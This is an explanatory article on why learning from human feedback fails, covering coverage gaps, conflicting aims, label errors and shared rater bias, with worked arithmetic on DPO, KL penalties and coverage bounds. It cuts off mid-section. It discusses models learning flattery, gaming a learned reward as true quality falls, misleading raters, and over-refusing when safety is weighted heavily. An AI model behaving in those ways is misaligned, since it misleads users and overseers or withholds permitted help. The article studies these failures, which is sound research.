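# Why learning from human feedback fails: limited coverage, conflicting objectives or dataset errors

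## How models learn from human preferences, and three explanations of failure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their answers. Raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers fit a scoring model to many thousands of these choices, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The method suits goals, such as the right tone, that people can recognise but struggle to write down as rules.

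Models trained on human preferences tend to produce flattery and answers that score well without being better, and they perform worse in situations unlike those in their training data. Researchers explain these persistent faults in two broad ways. The first explanation is structural. The labels cover too few situations, and people disagree or the developer's own aims conflict, so no single model can satisfy all the labels. The second is that some labels are wrong, in which case somebody could find and correct them. The distinction matters to a developer with a fixed budget, who has to choose between checking old labels, collecting new ones and switching to another method.

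### One pair of answers, followed through training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, and afterwards it only continues the text it is given. Developers first fine-tune it on example questions and answers so that it replies to requests. The resulting model is called the *reference policy*. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning and here means a model that assigns a probability to every possible answer y for each prompt x.

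Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised in September 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One possible answer bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer answer acknowledges that this sounds stressful, suggests doing one quick rehearsal and choosing the one or two points that matter most, and tells the user to rest. To make training data, a developer samples two such answers from the model and shows them to a rater, who labels one as better, say, the warm one. The prompt, the two answers and the label form a *preference pair*.

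That label records only which answer the rater preferred, not how much better the warm answer was or why the rater liked it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of the problem this can cause. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognizes their value only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks they are worth nothing. Type A then wins 60% of the comparisons, although type B is worth more on average.

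The next step turns the pairs into a *reward model*. This is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that puts out a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and an answer. To connect these numbers with the labels, developers assume the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

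Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores a warm answer at 1 and a blunt one at 0. The predicted chance that a rater picks the warm answer is then σ(1), or about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the warm answer and 1.31 if the rater picks the blunt one. If 73% of a large group of raters choose the warm answer, the average loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1. The fitted gap is therefore the raters' split expressed as log-odds. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, because the loss depends only on the gap.

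Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The developer takes a set of prompts, lets the model answer them, scores the answers with the reward model and shifts the policy π towards the high scorers. Left alone, this drifts into strange territory, so the developer subtracts a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.) The objective is

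maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with a weight β that the developer chooses. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, make the starting point of their own method. With k = 1/β for the optimisation strength, it is

π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) × exp(k × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The trained model, in other words, is the reference policy reweighted by exp(k × reward). Real training algorithms only approximate this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula as an idealisation that holds best near the end of a long run with a flexible enough model. (They write β for the strength that appears here as k.)

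In the nervous presenter example, suppose the reference policy gives the blunt answer 60% of the time and the warm one 40%. With k = 1, the warm answer rises to 64%, and with k = 5 it rises to 99%. A 73 to 27 split in preferences can therefore produce a model that almost always gives the warm answer. Whether that is a problem depends on who preferred the blunt answer, which the formula doesn't include.

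The exponential can also make a very rare answer common if the reward model overrates it. For example, a third answer might offer only soothing and no advice. The reference policy produces it once in 10,000 tries, and no rater has ever seen it. If the reward model wrongly scores it at 6, its share after training is about 2% with k = 1 and 82% with k = 2. This is the arithmetic behind *overoptimisation*, in which the learned reward keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it, so an answer with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

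Many developers skip the separate reward model and use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. They turned the solution above around, so that the reward becomes β × log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

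For the presenter, each update makes the warm answer more likely and the blunt one less likely. The change is larger when the model currently ranks the blunt answer higher. DPO takes less compute because it doesn't require sampling from the model during training. In its basic form, the policy therefore learns from a fixed set of pairs, even as its own answers change. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using pairs sampled from the reference policy. When only an existing public dataset is available, they first train the reference policy on the preferred answers to reduce the mismatch between that policy and the data.

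RLHF is no longer the only part of this late phase of training. Lambert describes three parts, in order: fine-tuning on example answers, RLHF, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. The datasets have also grown. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used 33,000 prompts for its reward model. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs of *on-policy data*, meaning that the model in training generated the answers.

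### Three explanations, and a case that fits none of them

*Limited coverage* means that the preference pairs leave out part of what the trained model will meet or produce. Prompt coverage is limited when situations are missing, as when the data includes many nervous presenters but nobody whose panic is a medical emergency. The purely soothing answer above is a gap in response coverage, which concerns the answers in the data. These failures can happen even if every label is right, because the reward model has to extrapolate where it has no data. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues that nobody can simply buy enough data, since there are billions of users and contexts and even well-resourced collections contain only hundreds of thousands of judgements. Tülu 3's million pairs exceed the paper's figure for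 such collections, but hardly by enough to weaken its argument.

*Conflict* means that correct labels disagree. Some people who panic before a talk want comfort and others want to be told to get on with it, so raters from the two groups can prefer different responses and each label the pair correctly by their own standards. A developer's aims can also conflict. If the presenter asks whether to borrow a friend's prescription tablets for nerves, the most obliging answer is not the safest one. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, attributes part of the problem to reward models that combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one score, so that a gain on one can be a loss on the other, and giving safety more weight tends to produce a model that refuses too much.

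An *isolated dataset error* is a label that the rater or the developer would correct on a second look and that is unrelated to other errors. For example, a rater might mean to click on the warm answer but click on the blunt one instead. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay raters per example, which rewards haste. These errors do less damage than one might expect. If a random fifth of the labels on the presenter pair flip, the warm answer's share falls from 73% to 64% and the fitted gap from 1 to about 0.57. The warm answer still ranks higher, and a somewhat larger k makes up for much of the lost gap. Random flips reverse a ranking only when they affect more than half the labels, or when there are so few labels that the ranking depends on chance.

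Mistakes and disagreement can look the same in preference data. If 100 raters all prefer a warm answer to a blunt one but 27 choose the blunt one by mistake, the labels are the same as if those 27 had preferred it. Telling the two cases apart requires more information, such as the same raters' answers when asked again. Asking them again later is often impossible, because the datasets open to outside analysis do not reliably identify raters (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

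The same paper helps explain the fourth case, *systematic rater bias*, in which many raters' judgments are skewed in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk ask what happens if long, distressing shifts change what raters reward. If the effects are independent and scatter around a stable preference, they behave like noise and more labels dilute them, but effects that persistently skew ratings in one direction survive averaging, even when each rater works alone. When raters also share conditions, checks based on agreement can miss the bias because the raters agree with one another. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no evidence that stress has skewed any particular dataset. The statistical point applies to any shared bias, whatever its cause.

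Shapira and colleagues give such a tilt an exact definition for one important bias, the preference for answers that agree with the user. Let the presenter add that rehearsing only makes speakers worse. Some answers go along with this and others correct it. Take every pair with one answer of each kind, write the agreeing answer's chance of winning as log-odds, and average:

B(x) = average of log[P(agreeing beats correcting) / P(correcting beats agreeing)]

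Where the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement exactly when B(x) is above zero. Where the fit is imperfect, this still holds as long as the tilt is large compared with the misfit. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more of the same pairs will not remove the bias.

B(x) averages the strength of preferences rather than counting wins, so a few strong judgements can outweigh many weak ones. For example, if the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine out of ten kinds of pair but only 5% of the time in the tenth, B(x) is slightly negative and the learned reward favours correction.

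These definitions lead to different predictions about what a developer will see after changing the data in one way and leaving the rest alone.

| Explanation | Correct the labels on the same pairs | Collect more pairs of the same kind | Add new situations and answers | Change the raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited coverage | No change: the labels were right | Little change: the gaps stay open | Failure shrinks where the new data fall | Little change |
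| Conflict | No change: there is nothing to correct | No change, except a better estimate of the split | Little change; new conflicts may turn up | Failure moves to whichever group the new raters leave out; opposed aims stay opposed |
| Isolated dataset errors | Failure goes away | Failure shrinks as errors average out | Little beyond the effect of extra data | Failure shrinks if the new raters are more careful |
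| Systematic rater bias | Depends on the corrector: the same raters repeat the tilt, an outside check can remove it | No change: the model learns the tilt more exactly | The tilt spreads to the new situations | Failure shrinks if the new raters lack the tilt |

A *structural failure* is one that remains after correcting isolated errors and collecting more data of the same kind. Limited coverage and conflicting objectives both meet that test. Systematic bias is harder to classify because it also survives more data, but it is in the labels, and different raters or a fact-check might remove it. Classifying it as either a structural failure or a dataset error would settle much of the dispute by definition, so it needs its own row.

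The table assumes that a dataset has only one of these problems, but real datasets can have several at once. Isolated errors do the most harm where coverage is thinnest, because a rare prompt has no similar examples to offset a bad label. "More pairs of the same kind" must also mean that both the prompts and the answers come from the same sources as before. If a developer collects new pairs from the current policy and the model improves, the cause may be better coverage of responses rather than the extra data alone.

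### Where researchers draw the line

Much of the literature does not separate these cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists as "common sources of preference-data error" a bias towards long answers, conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the unusual outputs that a policy produces late in training. Only the bias towards long answers is a fault in the labels, and it is a systematic error that annotators share rather than a set of random mistakes. The textbook sensibly proposes a different remedy for each problem: length-controlled evaluation for the bias, policy-specific guidelines for the conflicts, and repeated rounds of data collection for the unusual outputs.

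The July 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues is still the most thorough attempt to separate tractable problems from fundamental ones. It classifies 13 of 23 problems as tractable and 10 as fundamental. A problem is fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. The survey describes the distinction as soft and gives a short reason for each classification.

Simple mistakes by raters are classed as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them, though they never disappear entirely. The fundamental problems include reward models that generalise badly even from correctly labelled data, because no finite sample can represent an unlimited range of situations. They also include the use of one reward function for a diverse society, which the paper describes as a limit of AI alignment generally, not of RLHF in particular. So far, this division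 fits the distinction between errors and structural problems quite well.

Systematic bias appears among both the tractable and the fundamental problems. Harmful biases among raters count as tractable, since developers can select and train raters better. But a persuasive model's ability to mislead raters counts as fundamental, since training cannot remove human fallibility, especially while the model is under pressure to exploit it. Among coverage problems, the drift between a policy and its ageing reward model is tractable because fresh labels help, while the incomplete coverage of any finite sample is fundamental. The classification depends on whether the remedy would still be RLHF, which is different from whether the failure would survive corrected labels and more of the same data. For example, more pairs of the old kind will not fix a stale reward model, but new pairs from the current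 policy may, and collecting them is still RLHF. These classifications are expert judgements, not measurements, so they show where informed people expected the limits to be in 2023.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) names "competing objectives" and "mismatched generalization" as two causes of failed safety training. These correspond roughly to conflicting objectives and limited coverage.

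The strongest recent statement of the structural view is a philosophical one, Spizzirri's *The Specification Trap* (2026, first posted in December 2025). Spizzirri argues that better data or algorithms will not fix the failures of RLHF, for three reasons. Records of what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose. Human values are plural and sometimes have no common measure, so a single reward has to suppress real conflicts. Any fixed description of values goes out of date as the AI system changes the world around it. Spizzirri adds that the usual repairs undercut one another. Richer data about choices, for example, only records more of the conflicts that a single reward cannot express.

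The second and third parts are more radical forms of conflict and limited coverage. The first falls outside every row of the table because it applies even to perfect labels. Spizzirri observes that a rater's click looks the same in the record whether it expresses a deep commitment, a whim or a misreading. Asking the rater again can resolve some of this ambiguity, since a rater who misread the answers will usually change the label, which makes the error explanation testable. However, asking again cannot show whether the settled preference was a good one.

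Spizzirri's structural argument covers only static specifications, which stop updating from the process they govern, and does not claim to prove that the current approach cannot work. Spizzirri accepts that frequent retraining can keep the gap tolerable and that closed specifications are often adequate for bounded, supervised tools, but worries about increasingly autonomous systems. How fast the gap opens and how often a developer would need to retrain are empirical questions that a philosophical argument doesn't settle.

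In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat a learned reward as a proxy for some target, such as real usefulness. In their account, the target may improve along with the proxy under harder optimisation, stall or get worse, depending on the data, the objective and the test. They also propose a "trilemma" between optimising well, staying faithful to the intended target and generalising robustly, which they offer as a checklist for engineers and not as an impossibility result.

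They also say that a claim of overoptimisation would be weakened if stronger optimisation improved both the learned reward and an independently measured target, across random seeds and data shifts chosen beforehand. Establishing a cause takes more than a correlation or a worrying symptom; it requires an experiment that changes one factor, such as the optimisation strength or the amount of misspecification, and measures both the proxy and the target.

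Independent evaluation matters most when the bias is systematic. If the raters who labelled the training pairs also judge the finished model, they will approve of the bias they introduced, and the proxy will seem to match the target. In the case of the user who thinks rehearsal makes speakers worse, a second panel that also prefers agreement would rate the flattering answer highly, whereas checking whether rehearsal actually helps would reveal the error.

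## What theory says about gaps in the preference data

Suppose one answer makes up 0.1% of the answers in a preference dataset, and the reward model overestimates its reward by 3 but scores every other answer correctly. The average squared error is only 0.001 × 3² = 0.009, so a developer who tests the reward model on more data from the same source will measure little error. But if a policy always gives that one answer, the reward model will overestimate the policy's average reward by 3.

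Even with a KL penalty, a policy can end up putting most of its probability on an overrated answer. If all the answers are actually equally good, the formula for the trained policy raises the overrated answer's probability from 0.1% to 89% at optimisation strength k = 3.

Theorists describe gaps in coverage with a ratio: how often the trained policy gives an answer, divided by how often the data contain it. Here the ratio is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. Averaging it over the trained policy's own answers gives a coverage coefficient C, and a standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) then limits the damage:

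average reward error of the trained policy ≤ √(C × average squared error on the data)

In the example the right-hand side is √(1,000 × 0.009) = 3, so the limit is exact, but it describes the worst case. If the error had been on an answer that the policy ignores, it would have done no harm, even with the same C. A large C means that good test results on the data guarantee little.

### How much of the answer space the data must cover

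*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how much coverage RLHF and DPO each need. In its setting, the reference policy generates both answers in each pair, and a Bradley-Terry model with a single hidden reward generates the labels. This rules out conflict between raters and systematic bias, so any failure comes from coverage or chance.

The strongest condition is *global coverage*. It requires a constant C_glo such that, for every policy π, every prompt x in use and every answer y,

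π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ≤ C_glo

Since "every policy" includes policies that always give the same answer, the reference policy must give each possible answer a probability of at least 1/C_glo. This condition is hard to meet for language. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token answers, so C_glo must be at least that large. The weaker condition, *KL-ball coverage*, applies the same requirement only to policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy stays below some limit, and the constant may grow with the limit.

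Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, whereas KL-ball coverage is enough for RLHF. To see why, suppose the reference policy gives the nervous presenter warm and blunt answers but never the purely soothing one. DPO's loss compares how much the probability of each labelled answer has risen or fallen relative to the reference policy, so the loss does not change if the warm and blunt answers both lose 10% of their probability. The lost probability can all go to the soothing answer, which the data don't cover. Because the reference policy never gives that answer, the KL divergence then becomes infinite, and the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO falls to minus infinity.

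The actual proof is stricter than this sketch because it requires DPO's implicit reward to be almost exactly right on every answer in the data. Even then, with an error of 0.01 and β = 0.1, nearly 10% of the probability can move to answers outside the data. But the proof only establishes that such a policy is compatible with the data, and real training may never produce it. The proof also relies on an answer having a probability of exactly zero, while language models normally give every string some tiny probability. Global coverage therefore technically holds for them, but with a constant so large that the guarantee is useless.

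RLHF avoids this problem because it samples the policy's own answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them, including answers missing from the preference data. If the learned rewards stay between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy cannot exceed 2R/β, because moving away from the reference can add at most 2R in reward to offset the penalty. The policy's shortfall is then at most of the order of the KL-ball constant times the square root of the average squared reward error. This guarantee would also fail if the reward model gave an unseen answer an unlimited score, but developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

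The comparison suggests a fix for DPO, which Song and colleagues call HyPO. It keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the current policy, which need no labels. In a summarisation test with two small models, HyPO cut the divergence from the reference policy by 40% and 29%. Part of DPO's coverage problem can therefore be addressed without more human feedback.

Song and colleagues point out that the KL penalty is still a weak safeguard. If a policy gives 10% of its probability to an answer that the reference policy produces once in a million tries, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100,000, but the KL divergence is only about 1.06. If the answer is a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the ratio rises to 100 million, but the divergence rises only to about 1.75. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio, whereas the reward error can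 grow with the ratio. For a given divergence, the worst ratio can be as large as exp(divergence / the policy's probability of that answer).

### Pessimism about poorly covered answers

If the data say too little about an answer, either nobody could have done better with them or the training method used them badly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that overoptimisation is in good part the second kind of problem. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

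D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ × average over the reference policy's answers of (π / π_ref − 1)²

This equals (C − 1)/2, so the new penalty directly penalizes the quantity under the square root in the inequality above. When the answer in the last example becomes a thousand times rarer, C rises from about 10,000 to about 10 million. By using this penalty, the developer applies *pessimism*, the principle of valuing each option at the low end of what the data support. The policy moves towards an answer that the data barely cover only if its estimated reward is very high.

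With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a KL penalty lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to about 22,000, while the chi-squared penalty allows a factor of roughly 11. Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, makes a one-line change to DPO. It replaces log z, where z = π / π_ref, with z + log z and clips extreme values. They keep the logarithm only because DPO's algebra only works if every probability stays above zero.

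Their paper uses an example with four answers to separate the two kinds of problem. An ordinary answer, worth 0.5, makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare answers make up 0.5% each. The developer knows that one of them is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. A worthless filler answer makes up the remaining 49%. With 100 preference pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. Both possibilities then fit the labels equally well, and the reward model may learn the wrong one.

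With β = 0.1 for both methods, the KL-penalised policy puts 60% of its probability on the worthless rare answer and gets an average true reward of 0.20, less than the reference policy's 0.26 before training. With the same mistaken reward model, the chi-squared policy puts 3% on the worthless answer and 93% on the ordinary one, and gets 0.47. Strengthening the KL penalty raises the average true reward to at most about 0.42, because a stronger penalty soon limits the probability of the ordinary answer as well. Huang and colleagues show that the difference widens with more data, with the KL method converging exponentially more slowly even when each method uses its best β.

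Neither method finds the good rare answer, and no method could have found it from those pairs, so a developer who wants it has to collect new data. Performing worse than the reference policy, however, was avoidable with the existing data.

The general guarantee has the same form. Against any comparison policy π*, the shortfall of χPO shrinks like √(C*/n), where C* measures how well the data cover π* alone and n is the number of pairs. For KL-based methods, the corresponding term depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. Huang and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry labels with a bounded reward, a model family that contains the ideal penalised policy, and bounded implicit rewards. To get this rate, the developer also has to tune β to C*, which is unknown; without tuning, the rate worsens to C*/√n. The constant factor in the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards,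 because raters almost never choose the worse of two answers whose rewards are far apart, and so their choices carry little information about the size of the gap.

In a preliminary summarisation test, χPO and DPO performed about equally at the usual settings. With β at a tenth of its usual value and four passes through the data, DPO's win rate dropped to 0.5% while χPO's stayed at 52%.

Both papers also discuss DPO's puzzling tendency to make both the preferred and the rejected answers less likely during training. Song and colleagues show that this can happen while the model is improving. If the data contain only mediocre answers, a model with the right structure can extrapolate to better ones outside the data, and making those more likely means making the answers in the data less likely. In Huang and colleagues' four-answer example, the same drop occurs as the model collapses onto a worthless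 answer. A developer therefore cannot tell from falling probabilities alone whether a model is improving or collapsing.

The Bradley-Terry assumption matters here because it rules out preferences that run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, as majority votes sometimes do. No set of scores can reproduce such preferences, so the natural goal becomes a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two cases in which the data cover such a policy well, with a ratio of at most 2, and prove that every algorithm fails on at least one of them at every sample size. In that case, some rival beats the trained policy at least 53% of the time on average. The loss is small, but more pairs of the same kind never reduce it. Showing that an answer is unbeatable requires comparing it with its strongest rivals, including those that the reference policy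 never generates.

### New pairs from the current policy

A developer can also collect preference data on answers that the current policy generates. In on-policy DPO, the policy generates a batch of answer pairs, raters label them, DPO trains the policy on the batch, and the updated policy generates the next batch. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that coverage improves over these rounds.

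The analysis covers a simple family of policies that reweight the reference policy by exp(θ · features), where θ is a list of adjustable weights. If the current weights are within distance r of the ideal ones, training on a batch of n preference pairs reduces the squared distance to about C(r)/n, where C(r) measures how poor coverage can be at distance r. Coverage improves as the distance shrinks, so the next batch is more informative. With large enough batches, the distance shrinks by a constant factor each round.

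On-policy DPO can need far fewer preference pairs than methods that use only pairs from the original policy. To get within ε of the ideal weights from a starting distance of at most R, a developer using only the original policy's pairs needs on the order of C/ε² of them, where C is the coverage coefficient at the starting distance. On-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε). If C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, on-policy DPO needs about 3,900 pairs instead of 100,000, ignoring constants. The C/ε² scaling is a lower bound for every method limited to the original policy's pairs, so no algorithm can avoid it without other data.

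However, on-policy training does not solve the problem of poor initial coverage. The first batch must contain on the order of C pairs, and C can grow exponentially with the distance to the target. If the starting policy hardly ever writes a good answer, training can't get started. Kim and colleagues suggest taking half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and answers, chosen to provide as much information as possible about every feature. Two rounds are then enough, whatever the initial coverage. But choosing the set requires a calculation over every possible prompt and answer, which is feasible in a small mathematical model and hard to imagine for open-ended text.

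The proofs also assume that labels follow the true reward through the Bradley-Terry model. Kim and colleagues note that the policy otherwise converges to whatever the labeller prefers. With raters who share a taste for agreement, fresh data would take the policy to the flattering target faster. And although the answers change from round to round, the prompts keep coming from the same distribution. (Trials of online against offline training, which come later, test the practical benefit.)

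### Gaps in the prompts

The guarantees so far, even those that assume global coverage, concern only coverage of responses. Song and colleagues require global coverage only for prompts in the training distribution, and they measure success on that same distribution. If no presenter in the data has chest pains, a policy can satisfy the condition and still tell a presenter who has them to breathe slowly and rehearse once more.

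Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) do address prompts in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They use n for the number of prompts instead of preference pairs, and assume that the developer can look up the true reward of any answer to those prompts. They also assume that the reward is linear in a fixed list of features. Because their setting doesn't involve learning a reward from human choices, the result only covers how well a policy trained on n prompts does on new ones.

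*Feature coverage* is the assumption that the features of any new prompt and answer are a combination of patterns already present in the n training prompts, plus a leftover no larger than about 1/n. Under this assumption, the policy's shortfall falls as n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many prompts. The rate does not depend on the number of features, and it also holds for ordinary gradient ascent run for about n² steps.

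This is a useful reply to the worry that the space of possible features is too large for any dataset, but a weaker one to the worry about rare situations, because the leftover has to be small for *every* prompt. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 involves a medical emergency with features that no other prompt shares. A sample of 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time, and the leftover for that prompt is then as large as it can be. Feature coverage fails for that dataset, so the guarantee no longer applies. In effect, Li and colleagues assume that the gaps in the prompts close quickly and show that the policy's shortfall then closes too.

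How well feedback on one prompt predicts approval on another depends on how complex the pattern of human approval can be. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study a system that samples several answers from a fixed reference policy and must pick an acceptable one. For training, raters mark which of the sampled answers are acceptable. The reference policy must give an acceptable answer with some minimum probability on practically every prompt. If that minimum is 5%, then 93 sampled answers will include an acceptable one at least 99% of the time.

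A list of prompts with two answers each can be labelled in many ways, by marking one answer in each pair as good and the other as bad. If the family of possible reward functions includes one that matches each possible labelling, then labels on some pairs cannot be used to infer the rest. Hanneke and colleagues call the length of the longest such list the *alignment dimension*, and prove that learning succeeds with finite data exactly when this number is finite. A finite sample can therefore be enough for an unlimited range of prompts, but only if approval follows some pattern from one situation to the next. This qualifies the argument in the survey by Casper and colleagues that finite data cannot represent every prompt.

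The table collects what each result assumes.

| Result | Answers | Prompts | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, on DPO | The data must cover every possible answer | Same distribution in training and use | Bradley-Terry labels, bounded true reward |
| Song and colleagues, on RLHF | The data must cover all policies within a KL limit | Same distribution | As above, with a bounded learned reward |
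| Huang and colleagues | The data must cover the policy to match | Same distribution | Bradley-Terry labels, bounded rewards |
| Kim and colleagues | The first batch must be large enough for the initial gap | Same distribution in every round | Bradley-Terry labels from an exact source |
| Li and colleagues | Rewards available for all answers | New features almost contained in old ones | True linear rewards, no human choices |
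| Hanneke and colleagues | Acceptable answers must have a minimum probability | Same distribution | Correct marks for acceptable answers |

Even when the distribution stays the same, it may give too little weight to situations that matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. One model predicts human steering slightly better than another on wide roads but has a 50% chance of hitting a rare hazard. Because wide roads are common, this model can have the lower average loss. The fault can remain even with unlimited data and exact optimization, so it meets the definition of a structural failure even though no situation is missing from the data.

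Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single average with many separate requirements. Each has its own situations, measure of loss and pass mark, and the aim is to violate as few as possible. Once a car meets the requirement for smoothness on wide roads, driving more smoothly there no longer improves its result. The developer holds some requirements back from training and uses them to test whether success carries over. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, the simplest version of the test needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 fresh examples to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a more efficient version. Both versions depend on drawing requirements independently from a population that represents what people want. How to build that population remains open, and someone must still think to include situations such as medical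 emergencies.

### A bound for biased feedback on rare prompts

Gaps in coverage and biased labels come together in Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*. A share α of prompts is "hard", and two possible worlds differ only in which answers are better on those prompts. The learner may ask for up to n comparisons and then has to choose a policy without knowing which world is the real one. Gaikwad's main theorem states that, for any learner, the shortfall in the worse of the two worlds is at least

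(γ/4) × exp(−n α κ), where κ = 4ε × artanh(2ε)

Here γ is the average reward lost by following the other world's best policy, and ε is how far the labels on hard prompts tilt away from an even split. On all other prompts the labels are coin flips. In the proof, each label on a hard prompt adds at most κ to the evidence for telling the worlds apart. On average, n prompts include nα hard ones, so the expected total is at most nακ. A standard inequality turns this limit into a minimum chance of guessing wrong.

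The formula's guaranteed shortfall shrinks toward zero as the number of queries grows, contrary to the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, κ is about 0.081, and the exponential factor falls to 1% by about 5,700 queries and is practically zero by 100,000. The bound is also small from the start. Rewards run from 0 to 1 and the worlds differ on only 1% of prompts, so γ is at most 0.01 and the guaranteed shortfall is at most 0.0025.

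Gaikwad's second theorem proves that the gap closes for a learner with an oracle that flags the hard prompts. A shrinking lower bound alone does not prove this. The learner takes a majority vote over the labels on flagged prompts. After about 23,000 prompts, of which about 230 are hard and need a label, the shortfall drops to 1% of γ. So more data would close the gap, provided the labels differ between the two worlds.

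Read literally, Gaikwad's construction gives the labels the same distribution in both worlds. A label on a hard prompt favours the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in the first world and ½ − ε in the second. Suppose the warm answer is truly better in the first world and the blunt one in the second, which is how the paper's simulated environment flips the rewards. With ε = 0.1, raters in the first world pick the warm answer 60% of the time. Raters in the second world pick the blunt answer only 40% of the time, even though it is better, so they also pick the warm answer 60% of the time. Each label then carries no evidence about which world the learner is in, instead of κ, and in one of the two worlds the learner loses at least γ/2 however many labels it collects. The oracle doesn't help, because it reveals where the hard prompts are but not which way the raters lean.

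The proof works only if the warm answer wins 60% of comparisons in one world and 40% in the other, so the raters favour the truly better answer 60% of the time in both. They are noisy but honest, and the bound measures how long it takes to average out their noise on rare prompts.

The paper supports a different explanation of failure under each reading. Under the reading that the proof needs, more pairs of the same kind remove the problem, so it is not structural. Under the literal reading, the problem is systematic rater bias, and only evidence from outside the raters, such as a fact-check, can show which world is real. The literal claim is stronger and easy to prove, but the published formula doesn't describe it. A developer who relied on the formula when raters shared a bias could pay for 5,700 labels and learn nothing about which answer is better.

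Gaikwad also argues that stronger optimisation shifts weight towards the hard prompts whenever the learned score tends to be higher on them. The calculation is correct for a process that reweights prompts, but RLHF reweights the answers to each prompt, and users choose the prompts. The September 2025 version of the paper describes simulations of these effects but reports no results.

One of its smaller results does describe a loss that data cannot reduce. Suppose a developer has three aims, and on some share of prompts each aim calls for a different answer. Any answer to one of those prompts falls short on at least two aims. The formula for the loss includes how common such prompts are and how much is at stake for each aim, but not the number of labels.

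## What theory says about conflicting preferences and aims

Disagreement between users can mislead a reward model even with only two answers and unlimited labels. Suppose 60% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value of A is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and that of B is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64, so a developer who wants to satisfy users on average should train a model to give B.

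Suppose also that the raters are a fair sample of these users. Each rater picks A with probability σ(s × (value of A − value of B)), where the *choice sharpness* s measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. With s = 10, raters from the larger group pick A 88% of the time and raters from the smaller group almost never do, so A wins 0.6 × 0.88, or about 53%, of the comparisons. The reward model then scores A about 0.11 higher than B. If a developer starts from an even split and trains with k = 50, the resulting model gives A more than 99% of the time.

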